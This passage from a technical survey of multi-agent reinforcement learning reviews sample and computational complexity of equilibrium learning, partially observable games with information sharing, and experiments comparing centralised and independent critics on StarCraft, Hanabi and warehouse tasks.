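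These methods use features of the state and joint action together, as in the definition of a linear game in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022). The tabular case has one feature for every state and joint action, so $d = S\prod_i A_i$. The curse of multiagents therefore remains unless a small number of features can describe the joint actions.

### General-sum games and an equilibrium over policies

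For general-sum games, *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search among candidates that fit the data with a simpler optimisation. For each deterministic joint policy, the method computes an optimistic payoff, with a penalty for candidates that fit the data badly. An equilibrium oracle then solves the one-shot game in which each agent's actions are complete policies.

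This oracle can take a lot of computation even for a CCE, because the linear program's payoff table has an entry for every joint policy. For two agents with $2^{50}$ policies each, like the one in the section on V-learning, the table has about $10^{30}$ entries. The 2026 methods for robust learning, which protect agents against differences between the training game and the real one, make similar assumptions. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) calls an equilibrium oracle in every episode, and *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explicitly separates its sample guarantee from the computation the solver needs.

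### How many samples a central learner needs

Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, ask how many samples any method needs if one learner controls all the agents. The learner knows a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible games, one of which is the true one. It plays $T$ rounds, each with a joint policy of its choice, and then outputs a joint policy. Let $h^M(\pi)$ be the sum of what the agents could gain by deviating from $\pi$ in game $M$. Their measure of difficulty, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient, is

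$$\mathrm{dec}_\epsilon = \sup_{\bar M}\ \inf_{p,q}\ \sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\big[h^M(\pi)\big] \ :\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[D^2\big(M(\pi), \bar M(\pi)\big)\big] \le \epsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

The reference model $\bar M$ represents the learner's current estimate and can be any mixture of the possible games. The learner chooses a distribution $q$ of policies to explore with and a distribution $p$ of policies to output. The true game $M$ may be any game that looks almost the same as $\bar M$ under $q$, and the coefficient is how far $p$ can then be from an equilibrium. The distance $D^2$ is the sum over outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of each outcome's probabilities under $M$ and $\bar M$.

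Suppose two possible games differ only in one joint action, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 in one game and 0.6 in the other. The distance $D^2$ between the games for this joint action is about 0.01. If the learner tries it once every 100 rounds, the average distance per round is 0.0001, so the learner needs about $1/0.0001 = 10{,}000$ rounds, including about 100 tries of that joint action, to tell the games apart.

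Foster, Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can reduce its error to about $\mathrm{dec}_\epsilon$ with $\epsilon = \sqrt{\log|\mathcal{M}|/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound uses the same coefficient with a smaller $\epsilon$. For a CCE with error $\epsilon$ in a two-player one-shot game with $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions, a refined version of the upper bound gives about $(A_1+A_2)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which is optimal. The lower bound gives only $(A_1+A_2)/\epsilon$. With ten actions each and an error of 0.1, the two bounds are about 2,000 and 200 rounds.

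No measure that uses only the games' rewards and the statistical distances between pairs of games can close this gap. Foster, Foster and colleagues construct two sets of zero-sum games for which all these quantities are the same, but one set needs about $1/\epsilon$ rounds and the other about $1/\epsilon^2$. The gap does not arise for a single agent with a small set of possible problems. With several agents, the learner sees what each agent earned but not what it could have earned by deviating, and the problem is equivalent to that of a single agent that never sees its own reward.

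The term $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ brings back the curse of multiagents, since it is about $A^m$ for one-shot games with $m$ agents and $A$ actions each. For correlated equilibria and CCEs, the learner can replace it with the logarithm of the number of deviations available to one agent, but the coefficient must then cover all mixtures of the possible games. This works well for one-shot games but gives weak bounds for Markov games, because a mixture of two Markov games is generally not a Markov game. Early transitions can reveal which of the two games the agents are in, so what happens next can depend on the past as well as the current state.

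All these results count only samples. The upper bound assumes that the learner can find good distributions $p$ and $q$, which is a difficult optimisation problem. The lower bounds also hold for independent learners, because a central learner could always simulate them.

### A separate function for each agent

The agents can avoid modelling joint actions if each has its own class of functions $f_i(s,a_i)$. The function estimates what agent $i$ will earn on average, given how the others currently play. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* uses such classes in a method that extends V-learning. The agents keep all their earlier joint policies and repeat these steps:

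1. To reach step $h$ of an episode, they play a joint policy drawn at random from the earlier ones.
2. At step $h$, each agent runs a no-regret algorithm on its own actions. Their average play is an approximate CCE for that step.
3. Each agent estimates its own value of this new policy by regression and adds a bonus.
4. They go on to step $h-1$. After the first step, they add the complete new policy to the collection.

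No-regret learning replaces the equilibrium solver, and regression replaces the search. Both are computationally efficient with linear functions. The agents add random noise to the weights of a linear score and choose the action with the highest score, so one set of weights covers all states. In the basic version, they need shared random bits but exchange no messages. In a faster version, the collection changes only about $\log T$ times in $T$ iterations, and the agents communicate very briefly each time.

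The faster version finds a CCE in about $d^4H^6m^2A^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes with $d$ features per agent. For ten agents with ten actions and ten features each, ten steps and $\epsilon = 1$, this is $10^{17}$ episodes, too many to run in practice. But doubling the number of agents only quadruples the number of episodes.

Using separate functions also requires a strong assumption. An agent's values depend on what the others do, so its features must be able to express those values for many different policies of the others. The theorem requires this for policies that choose actions by linear scores. If the features had to work for every Markov policy, only games with few relevant states would qualify, and tabular methods would work just as well for those games.

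For more general functions, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* offers a second method, DOPMD, in which each agent keeps a probability for every policy in a fixed class. In each round, every agent draws a policy, and the agents take turns exploring while the others stick to the policies they drew. The exploring agent tries the policies whose values are most uncertain until it can estimate the value of all its policies, then updates their probabilities with Hedge. The agents need no communication or shared random bits while learning, but they need a common random number to play the resulting mixture of rounds.

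DOPMD covers linear-quadratic games, where the first method probably doesn't work because adding a bonus to a linear value estimate takes it outside the function class. But DOPMD has to estimate and store a number for every policy, and there may be exponentially many. The number of episodes grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, and the guarantee limits only what an agent can gain by deviating to policies in the policy class. Even if that class contains all Markov policies, an agent with memory might still gain a quarter of the highest possible total reward by deviating.

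The choice between joint and separate functions also matters in recent work on robust learning. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses joint features and describes robust learning with separate features as an open problem. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) addresses the problem of many agents in robust games with linear functions.

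## What changes when agents cannot see the full state?

Most of the methods described so far assume that every agent sees the full state. But a warehouse robot sees only what is in front of its camera, and a poker player can't see the opponent's cards. Such agents have to act on incomplete information, which may differ from one agent to another. This makes finding an equilibrium much harder, even for the types of equilibrium that are easy to compute when everyone sees the state.

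### Common and private information

The standard model is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), a Markov game in which the agents see signals about the state instead of the state itself. At each step $h$:

1. The environment is in a state $s_h$ that no agent sees directly.
2. It draws a joint observation $o_h = (o_{1,h}, \dots, o_{n,h})$ with probability $\mathbb{O}_h(o_h \mid s_h)$, and each agent receives only its own part.
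3. The agents act, and play continues as in any Markov game.

With a single agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). With several agents who all receive the same reward, it is a decentralised POMDP.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, divide what agent $i$ knows at step $h$ into two parts. The common information $c_h$ consists of the past observations and actions that all agents know, and the private information $p_{i,h}$ is everything else agent $i$ knows. The agent's policy can use both parts. The definitions of equilibrium stay the same, except that a deviating agent is also limited to the common information and its own private information.

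Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Two robots each choose a door, and both earn 1 if they both choose the right one and 0 otherwise. Each robot has a sensor that indicates the right door with probability 0.8, and the sensors' errors are independent. If the robots can't communicate, their best plan is for each to follow its own sensor, which succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If robot 1's reading is common information, both can follow it and succeed with probability 0.8. Sharing robot 2's reading as well doesn't raise this probability, because when the readings agree, the robots would have chosen that door anyway, and when they disagree, both doors are equally likely.

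### Reasoning about what the others have seen

A single agent can summarise everything it has seen in a belief, which is a probability for each state. If a single robot's sensor indicates left, the parcel is behind the left door with probability 0.8, and the robot updates this number by Bayes' rule after each later reading. With two robots, robot 1 also has to predict which door robot 2 will choose, which depends on robot 2's reading. If robot 1's sensor indicates left, the probability that robot 2's does too is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Over several steps, robot 1 has to consider everything robot 2 might have seen, and what robot 2 might think robot 1 has seen.

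These beliefs can also depend on the policies that the agents used earlier. In poker, a raise is strong evidence of a good hand if the opponent raises only with good hands, but no evidence if the opponent always raises. This is a problem for backward induction, which starts from the last step. It needs the agents' beliefs to solve that step, but it hasn't yet computed the earlier policies that those beliefs depend on.

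The number of policies is enormous. If an agent receives one of two observations at each of ten steps, there are $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{10} = 2{,}046$ possible sequences of one to ten observations. A deterministic policy picks an action for each sequence, so with two actions there are $2^{2046}$ policies, or about $10^{616}$.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the agent knows all the rules. Bernstein and co-authors proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a team is NEXP-hard. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but no such proof is known for PPAD-hard problems.

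Learning can also take exponentially many episodes if the observations give little information about the state. For example, if a lock has a ten-digit binary code and gives no feedback until the last digit, an agent may have to try all 1,024 codes.

### Few episodes, but an infeasible search

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, found a large class of POSGs that agents can learn from a reasonable number of episodes. In these games, which they call weakly revealing, two different probability distributions over states never produce the same distribution of joint observations. A number $\alpha > 0$ measures how clearly the observations distinguish different state distributions. The condition concerns only the joint observation, so any one agent's observations may be uninformative. If there are fewer joint observations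 than states, the agents can use the observations from several consecutive steps instead.

Their algorithm controls all the agents and resembles the optimistic search in the previous section, but it keeps a set of models of the game instead of a set of value functions. The set contains every model that fits the past data, including all agents' observations and actions, almost as well as the best model. In each episode, an oracle finds an equilibrium of a one-shot game over complete policies, in which each agent's payoff from a joint policy is the highest value that any model in the set gives that agent.

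To find an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and polynomial in $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of steps, states, joint actions and joint observations. The numbers of joint actions and joint observations can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the number of episodes can too.

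The computation is infeasible even in tiny games. For two agents with $2^{2046}$ policies each, the oracle's payoff table has about $10^{1232}$ entries, and each entry requires a search over models. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin leave efficient computation to future work.

They also prove a lower bound for a learner that controls only one agent and sees only its own observations and actions. In some two-player zero-sum games whose length is proportional to $L$, the learner's regret, meaning its shortfall from the reward it could guarantee itself against any opponent, grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first $2^L$ episodes. For $L = 20$, that is about a million episodes. The bound holds even if the opponent keeps to one fixed policy that the learner knows. In a Markov game, such an opponent would leave the learner with an ordinary decision problem, but here the learner's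 own observations may reveal too little about the state.

The difficulty disappears if, after each episode, the players can watch a replay of everyone's observations and actions, as many video games allow. The learner's regret then grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the opponents do, but the method again relies on an infeasible search.

### Why the agents need both sharing and informative signals

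Liu and Zhang avoid intractable oracles by assuming that the agents share some of their observations while they play. They consider five patterns, which earlier work in control theory introduced:

| Pattern | Common information at step $h$ | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | All observations and past actions | None |
| One-step delay | All observations and actions up to step $h-1$ | Each agent's newest observation |
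| One-way one-step delay | Agent 1's observations, agent 2's up to step $h-1$, all past actions | Agent 2's newest observation |
| Asymmetric delay, where only agent 1 influences the state | Agent 1's observations and past actions, agent 2's observations up to step $h-d$ | Agent 2's last $d$ observations |
| Delay of $d$ steps, where no agent influences the state | All observations up to step $h-d$ | Each agent's last $d$ observations |

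Cars in a fleet that report road conditions to each other with a short delay are an example of the second pattern. The fourth pattern can arise in a network where packets reach different computers at different times.

They also assume that the joint observations are informative. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the difference between the beliefs:

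$$\lVert \mathbb{O}_h^\top b - \mathbb{O}_h^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1.$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. In the example with two doors, being certain of the left door and being certain of the right door are beliefs that differ by 2. The readings they predict for one sensor have probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which differ by 1.2, so $\gamma = 1.2/2 = 0.6$. A perfect sensor has $\gamma = 1$, and a sensor that gives random readings has $\gamma = 0$.

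If either assumption is missing, computing an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, even for a CCE and even in zero-sum or fully cooperative games. Both proofs take an arbitrary POMDP and add a dummy agent with only one action.

Sharing information does not by itself make approximate equilibria quick to find. Suppose we add a dummy agent to a POMDP, and the dummy has only one policy and always receives the same meaningless observation. Its reward is the same as the original agent's in a cooperative game, and the opposite in a zero-sum game. Even if the agents share everything, the original agent learns nothing new. Because the dummy has only one policy, any approximate equilibrium must give the original agent a nearly optimal policy for the POMDP. An algorithm that finds such an equilibrium quickly would therefore also quickly find a nearly optimal policy for any POMDP.

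Informative observations alone aren't enough. Suppose the dummy sees the state perfectly but can't share it. The joint observation now reveals the state, so $\gamma = 1$, but the original agent still sees only its own signals and still has to solve the POMDP.

### Planning with a virtual coordinator

In all five sharing patterns, the probabilities of the state and of the agents' private information, given the common information, don't depend on the policies the agents used earlier, which makes backward induction possible again. With a one-step delay, for example, everyone knows all observations and actions up to the previous step, so nobody has to infer anything from how the others behaved. Only the newest observations are private, and they depend on the state alone. Poker doesn't have this property, because the players' cards stay private while their actions are public.

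The algorithm imagines a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator can't tell the agents which actions to take, because the best action may depend on private information. Instead, it gives each agent a prescription $\gamma_{i,h}$, a rule that assigns action probabilities to every possible piece of private information. (The letter is the same as for the observability condition, but the two are unrelated.) For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$ and every possible $c_h$, the algorithm does the following:

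1. It computes the probabilities of the state and of the agents' private information, given $c_h$.
2. It defines the value to each agent of a joint prescription:

$$Q_{i,h}(c_h, \gamma_{1,h}, \dots, \gamma_{n,h}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{i,h}(s_h,a_h) + V_{i,h+1}(c_{h+1}) \mid c_h, \gamma_{1,h}, \dots, \gamma_{n,h} \,\big].$$

3. It finds an equilibrium of the one-shot game in which each agent chooses a prescription, and stores the agents' values at this equilibrium as $V_{i,h}(c_h)$.

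The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because they all know $c_h$ and can look up their prescriptions in copies of the same table.

In the one-shot game, an agent with five actions and ten possible pieces of private information has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ deterministic prescriptions. But its expected value is linear in its own prescription, so a solver can work with $5 \times 10 = 50$ probabilities instead. No-regret learning then finds a CCE in general-sum games and a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and gradient methods find a Nash equilibrium in cooperative games. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is still PPAD-hard.

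In a cooperative game, the result may also be worse than what the team could achieve. The robots without communication would succeed 64% of the time if both followed their sensors, but they also have an equilibrium in which both always choose the left door and succeed half the time. Neither gains by switching alone, because if one followed its sensor while the other always went left, the team would succeed only 40% of the time. Liu and Zhang show that finding the best joint prescription is NP-hard even with two agents. The problem becomes easy if the game has extra structure, for example if private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything that the agents below it in a hierarchy know.

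### Keeping only recent information

The coordinator's table has a row for every possible value of the common information, and the work for each row grows with the number of possible combinations of private information. If agents remember everything they have seen and done, the product of these two numbers is at least

$$(OA)^{h-1},$$

where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. This is because the common and private information together must distinguish every possible history. Sharing more information moves it from private to common but doesn't make the product smaller. With $OA = 6$ and $h = 11$, the bound is $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$. Two agents with two observations and two actions each have $OA = 16$, which gives about 1.1 trillion.

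Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the common information from the last $L$ steps. The algorithm assumes that all states are equally likely at the start of this window, then updates this belief with the observations in the window. This works because informative observations gradually correct a wrong starting belief. Suppose the robots' past readings give the left door a probability of 0.9, but the robots discard those readings and start again from 0.5. Each new reading of "left" multiplies the odds of the left door by 4. After four such readings, the correct probability is 0.9996 and the robots' estimate is 0.996.

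If half of the new readings were "left" and half "right", the gap would not shrink at all. But long runs of uninformative readings are rare, so the error is small on average. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved in 2022 that, for a single agent, the average error is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$L \ge C\,\gamma^{-4} \log(S/\epsilon)$$

for some constant $C$, where $S$ is the number of states. Liu and Zhang extend this to several agents. An error of $\epsilon$ in the beliefs adds at most about $2H\epsilon + H^2\epsilon$ to what an agent could gain by deviating over $H$ steps. For ten steps and an error of 0.001, that is 0.12, when the highest possible total reward is 10.

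The running time is then

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(SH/\epsilon)},$$

apart from polynomial factors. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and states, so the time is quasi-polynomial. The numbers can still be very large. Suppose a game has three states, three joint observations, two joint actions and 1,000 steps, and the permitted error is 0.1. The full history has about $10^{777}$ possible values at the last step. If $C$ were 1, perfect observations would need a window of 11 steps, which allows about 363 million sequences. With $\gamma = 0.6$ the window would be 80 steps, with about $10^{62}$ sequences. The result therefore shows that these games avoid the worst-case hardness, but not that the method is practical when sensors are noisy.

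The same approach works when the agents don't know the rules, although Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction to a simpler problem may be valid for planning but useless for learning. Here the coordinator's beliefs depend on the transition and observation probabilities, which learners have to estimate. Trying every prescription would take too many episodes, so Liu and Zhang separately estimate two sets of probabilities that don't depend on the current prescription: those of each piece of private information given the recent common information, and those of each next observation given the recent common information, the private information and the joint action. The algorithm collects data with several exploratory policies, computes a candidate equilibrium from each data set, and then plays test episodes in which one agent at a time deviates. It keeps the candidate with the smallest gain from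 deviating. The number of episodes and the number of computing steps are both quasi-polynomial.

Liu and Zhang tested the method on two small benchmarks, with episodes of three to seven steps. It obtained higher reward than two earlier methods based on common information in nine of the ten cases. But both $O$ and $A$ grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the curse of multiagents remains, and they leave a fully decentralised version as an open problem.

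### Information that is available only during training

In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents share information only in the simulator. With the algorithm above, they must also share it during execution, because the policies take the common information as an input. Robots that follow such policies need a working radio link during every episode.

Pooling information during training can't in general replace sharing it during play. The dummy-agent proofs apply to a planner that knows all the rules of the game. Such a planner could simulate any training, including training that reveals the state at every step, and the problem would still be PSPACE-hard if the agents can't share information while acting. Sharing during play also helped in practice in Liu and Zhang's experiments, which trained agents on three cooperative benchmark tasks and varied how long each agent waited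 for the others' information. Shorter delays led to faster learning and higher final rewards with both a centralised and an independent version of PPO, except for the centralised version on one task.

Information available only during training can still reduce the number of episodes needed for learning. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) study two common ways of using it in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. In one of these, expert distillation, an expert that sees the state learns a policy, and a student that sees only its own observations learns to imitate the expert. Suppose a single robot can open one of the two doors or wait. The reward is 1 for the right door, −10 for the wrong one and 0 for waiting. The expert always opens the right door, so the student never learns to wait. If the student always opens the door indicated by its sensor, which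 is right 80% of the time, its average reward is $0.8 - 2 = -1.2$, which is worse than waiting. They prove that expert distillation can fail in this way even with unlimited data and informative observations.

Distillation works if the student can always determine the state from its history. The student then needs only polynomially many episodes and computing steps, even if it takes a long history to identify the state. In eight small test problems of this kind, distillation earned a higher average reward than the three other methods that Cai and colleagues tested, though in seven of them the lead was smaller than the reported spread.

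With several agents, the learners can first find an equilibrium of the Markov game in which everyone sees the state. Each agent then learns to infer the state from its own information. The inference must stay accurate when an agent deviates, because otherwise that agent might gain by deviating. The training episodes therefore include deviations by each agent in turn. If every agent can identify the state from its own information, and the agents' beliefs about the state don't depend on earlier policies, the procedure takes polynomial time. If the agents can identify the state only by combining their histories, even finding a CCE is PSPACE-hard.

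The other approach, asymmetric actor-critic, resembles the central critics described earlier. During training, the critic sees the state, while the actor sees only its history. The critic also needs the history, because the actor can behave differently in the same state after different histories. A critic that sees only the state averages over these cases, which biases the actor's updates. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy gradient estimates are unbiased when the critic's extra input is any signal that depends on the state, not just the state itself. In their experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better.

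The usual version of asymmetric actor-critic updates the policy only for the histories in the episodes it has just played, so the number of episodes it needs grows with its computation. Cai and colleagues prove that, under standard hardness assumptions, both are more than polynomial for some games with informative observations. Their version uses the visible states to learn how likely each state is after each recent history. It can then update the policy for all recent histories at once, weighting the critic's values by these probabilities. For a single agent, this reduces the number of episodes from quasi-polynomial to polynomial. The computation remains quasi-polynomial, which is the best possible even when the rules are known.

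For several agents that share information in the patterns above, a related method needs about $H^4SAO/\epsilon^2$ episodes, plus a polynomial number to learn the beliefs. With ten steps, four states, two agents with two actions and two observations each, and $\epsilon = 1$, the first term is 640,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes the simulator shows the exact state. Apart from this work, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes the theory of methods that train with extra information as largely unexplored.

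### Learning when to communicate

So far, the sharing pattern has been fixed. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let a team learn what to share and when. At each step, the agents first receive whatever a fixed protocol shares. Each agent then chooses which of its private observations and actions to send to all the others. Finally, the agents choose their actions. The team maximises its total reward minus the total communication cost, which depends on what the agents send.

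In the game with two doors, sharing robot 1's reading raises the probability of success from 0.64 to 0.8, so a message is worth sending if it reduces the reward by no more than 0.16. Robot 1 can achieve the same gain by sending a message only when its sensor indicates left, because robot 2 can then take silence to mean right. This halves the average number of messages, so each is worth sending if it reduces the reward by no more than 0.32.

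But silence means "right" only because robot 1 follows this particular rule. The beliefs given the common information now depend on the agents' policies, as they do in poker, so backward induction fails again.

Liu, You and Zhang show that the problem is intractable in general if the fixed protocol leaves the team with a "non-classical" information structure. They therefore focus on quasi-classical structures. In these, if an agent's action can influence what a teammate later knows, the teammate also learns what the agent knew when it acted. They give further conditions under which the structure stays quasi-classical after the extra messages, and show that the problem can become hard again if these conditions fail. When the conditions hold, they can convert the problem into one where beliefs don't depend on the policies. For several examples of such problems, the resulting algorithms need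 quasi-polynomial time and quasi-polynomially many episodes. The guarantees cover only teams with a common reward, and an agent can't send a message to just one teammate.

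## Does pooling information during training give better results in experiments?

Pooling information during training sometimes gives better results, but the gain is often small. On most standard tasks, agents that train with a central critic score about the same as agents that learn separately. The central critic helps most when agents see little of their surroundings and have to avoid obstructing each other, or when there are many agents. The "independent" agents in many of these experiments share a neural network and a reward, so they already pool a lot of information. Most of the tasks are also cooperative, and researchers score them by the team's reward rather than by how much an agent could gain by deviating.

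### StarCraft in 2020 and 2021

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. By 2020, leading methods for these battles, such as QMIX, used the full state to learn a joint value function.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 maps. Each agent's critic used only that agent's observations. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps. It also beat the published results of MAPPO, which is PPO with a central critic.

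A year later the gap had closed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) ran both methods on 23 maps with six random seeds each. The table shows median win rates in percent. The 2020 figures are those Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared, and the 2021 figures are from Yu and colleagues.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
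|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27m vs 30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 |

The central critic's input is probably part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that joining all the agents' observations into one long list worked badly, especially with many agents. The state the game provides is shorter, but it leaves out details about the individual unit, such as which enemies it can currently attack. A critic given only this state did worse on the harder maps, while one given both the state and the unit's own observations did well. A central critic can therefore perform worse than a local one if its input covers more of the battle but includes less about the unit it is scoring.

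With the better input, the win rates of MAPPO and IPPO were within four percentage points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps. On the other map, which has 27 agents, MAPPO's win rate was 24 points higher.

Hanabi shows a similar effect of team size. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also saw the agent's own cards during training. Yu and colleagues report these average scores over at least three seeds:

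| Players | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

In their football tasks the comparison is empty, because every agent already observes the full state.

### Why PPO in particular

Earlier independent learners had done much worse on the StarCraft maps, so something in PPO must help. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ be how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. PPO maximises

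$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent that played a good action half the time gains nothing in this formula by playing it more than 60% of the time after the update.

When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping, performance was poor on all six maps they tried, and a lower learning rate did not compensate. They suggest that clipping prevents sudden policy changes that would disrupt the other agents' learning. Yu and colleagues similarly found that weaker clipping, with $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or more, often gave worse results, as did reusing each batch of data too many times.

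Small changes in each agent's policy multiply across a team. If each of five agents makes its part of a joint action 20% more likely, the joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely. For 27 agents, the factor is 137, but it would be 3.7 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, which allows each agent a 5% increase. The slow policy changes that Erez and colleagues needed for their regret bounds serve a similar purpose to a small $\epsilon$.

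### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison of three independent learners, four methods with central critics, and two methods that decompose a joint value (VDN and QMIX). They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and then ran it with five seeds on every task.

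Methods such as Q-learning, which can reuse old experience, were trained for a tenth as many steps as the others. The cleanest comparisons are therefore between pairs that were trained for the same number of steps and differ mainly in the critic. One pair is IPPO and MAPPO. The other is IA2C and MAA2C, which are simpler actor-critic methods without clipping. The table gives the highest average return during training on some of the tasks. Returns are on a different scale in each environment.

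| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | IA2C | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Speaker and listener | −13.1 | −10.7 | −12.6 | −10.7 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, large grid | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
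| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 19.8 | 27.0 | 6.5 | 10.3 |

In the climbing game, a return of 175 means a payoff of 7 in each of 25 rounds, so none of these methods reached the payoff of 11. In the foraging task, a central critic makes little difference. In the warehouse, robots see only the 3-by-3 area around them and can block each other in the narrow passages. With four robots on the tiny map, MAPPO scores 55% more than IPPO. With two robots, which rarely get stuck, the advantage almost disappears. The StarCraft results are less consistent. On corridor, the central critic halves the return of the simpler method.

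The kind of central critic matters too. MAPPO and MAA2C estimate the value of the state alone. COMA and MADDPG, whose critics also take the joint action as input, were among the weakest methods on most tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute COMA's weak results to very noisy updates. VDN and QMIX did well in StarCraft and some navigation tasks but learned almost nothing in the warehouse, where rewards are rare.

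### Bias against variance

As described in an earlier section, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, if the critics are accurate, central and individual critics give the same average update, and the update is at least as noisy with a central critic as with individual critics. They also consider what happens while the critics are still learning.

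In the morning game, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks milk half the time, an individual critic learns that cereal is worth 1.5 on average, while a central critic learns that it is worth 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. Suppose the partner then starts picking milk 90% of the time, which raises cereal's average value to 2.7. The individual critic's estimate stays near 1.5 until it has trained on enough new breakfasts, and its updates are biased in the meantime. The central critic's two values are still correct, but its score for cereal keeps switching between 3 and 0 depending on the partner's drink.

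Private observations add noise in the same way. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its action matches a random bit that only its partner observes, and −1 otherwise. An individual critic gives both actions a value of 0. A central critic that takes the bit as input gives the matching action a value of 1 and the other −1, but the agent can't use this difference because it doesn't observe the bit.

Lyu and colleagues compared individual and central critics on a wide range of tasks, usually with 20 runs per method. Results were similar on most tasks, and where they clearly differed, the individual critics usually did better. In one task, two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for noisy hints before opening one. Opening the right door together earns a reward of 20, and opening different doors brings a penalty of 100. Agents with a central critic stopped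 listening and opened an agreed door at the first step. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

The central critics that Lyu and colleagues tested take every agent's actions and history as input, like the weaker central methods in the nine-algorithm comparison. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with MAPPO's lead in the warehouse. In their 2024 paper, they expect central critics to learn more stably when there is a moderate number of agents. With more agents, the central critic's updates become noisier, and so do the targets that individual critics learn from.

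### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies also test central controllers, which choose the joint action for all agents. In experiments by de Kock and colleagues, the controller that overtook IPPO in small games was also competitive on foraging tasks with few agents. IPPO did as well as the controller in one of the small games, which tests only whether agents can find a rare good joint action. On warehouse and StarCraft-like tasks, the controller learned slowly and needed much more memory as the number of joint actions grew.

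*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* compares independent and central Q-learning using tables instead of neural networks. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, and each team uses one of the two methods. The study tests all four pairings of methods, with six combinations of speed and stamina, two grid sizes and ten seeds. Either predator can catch prey alone, so teamwork is possible but not necessary.

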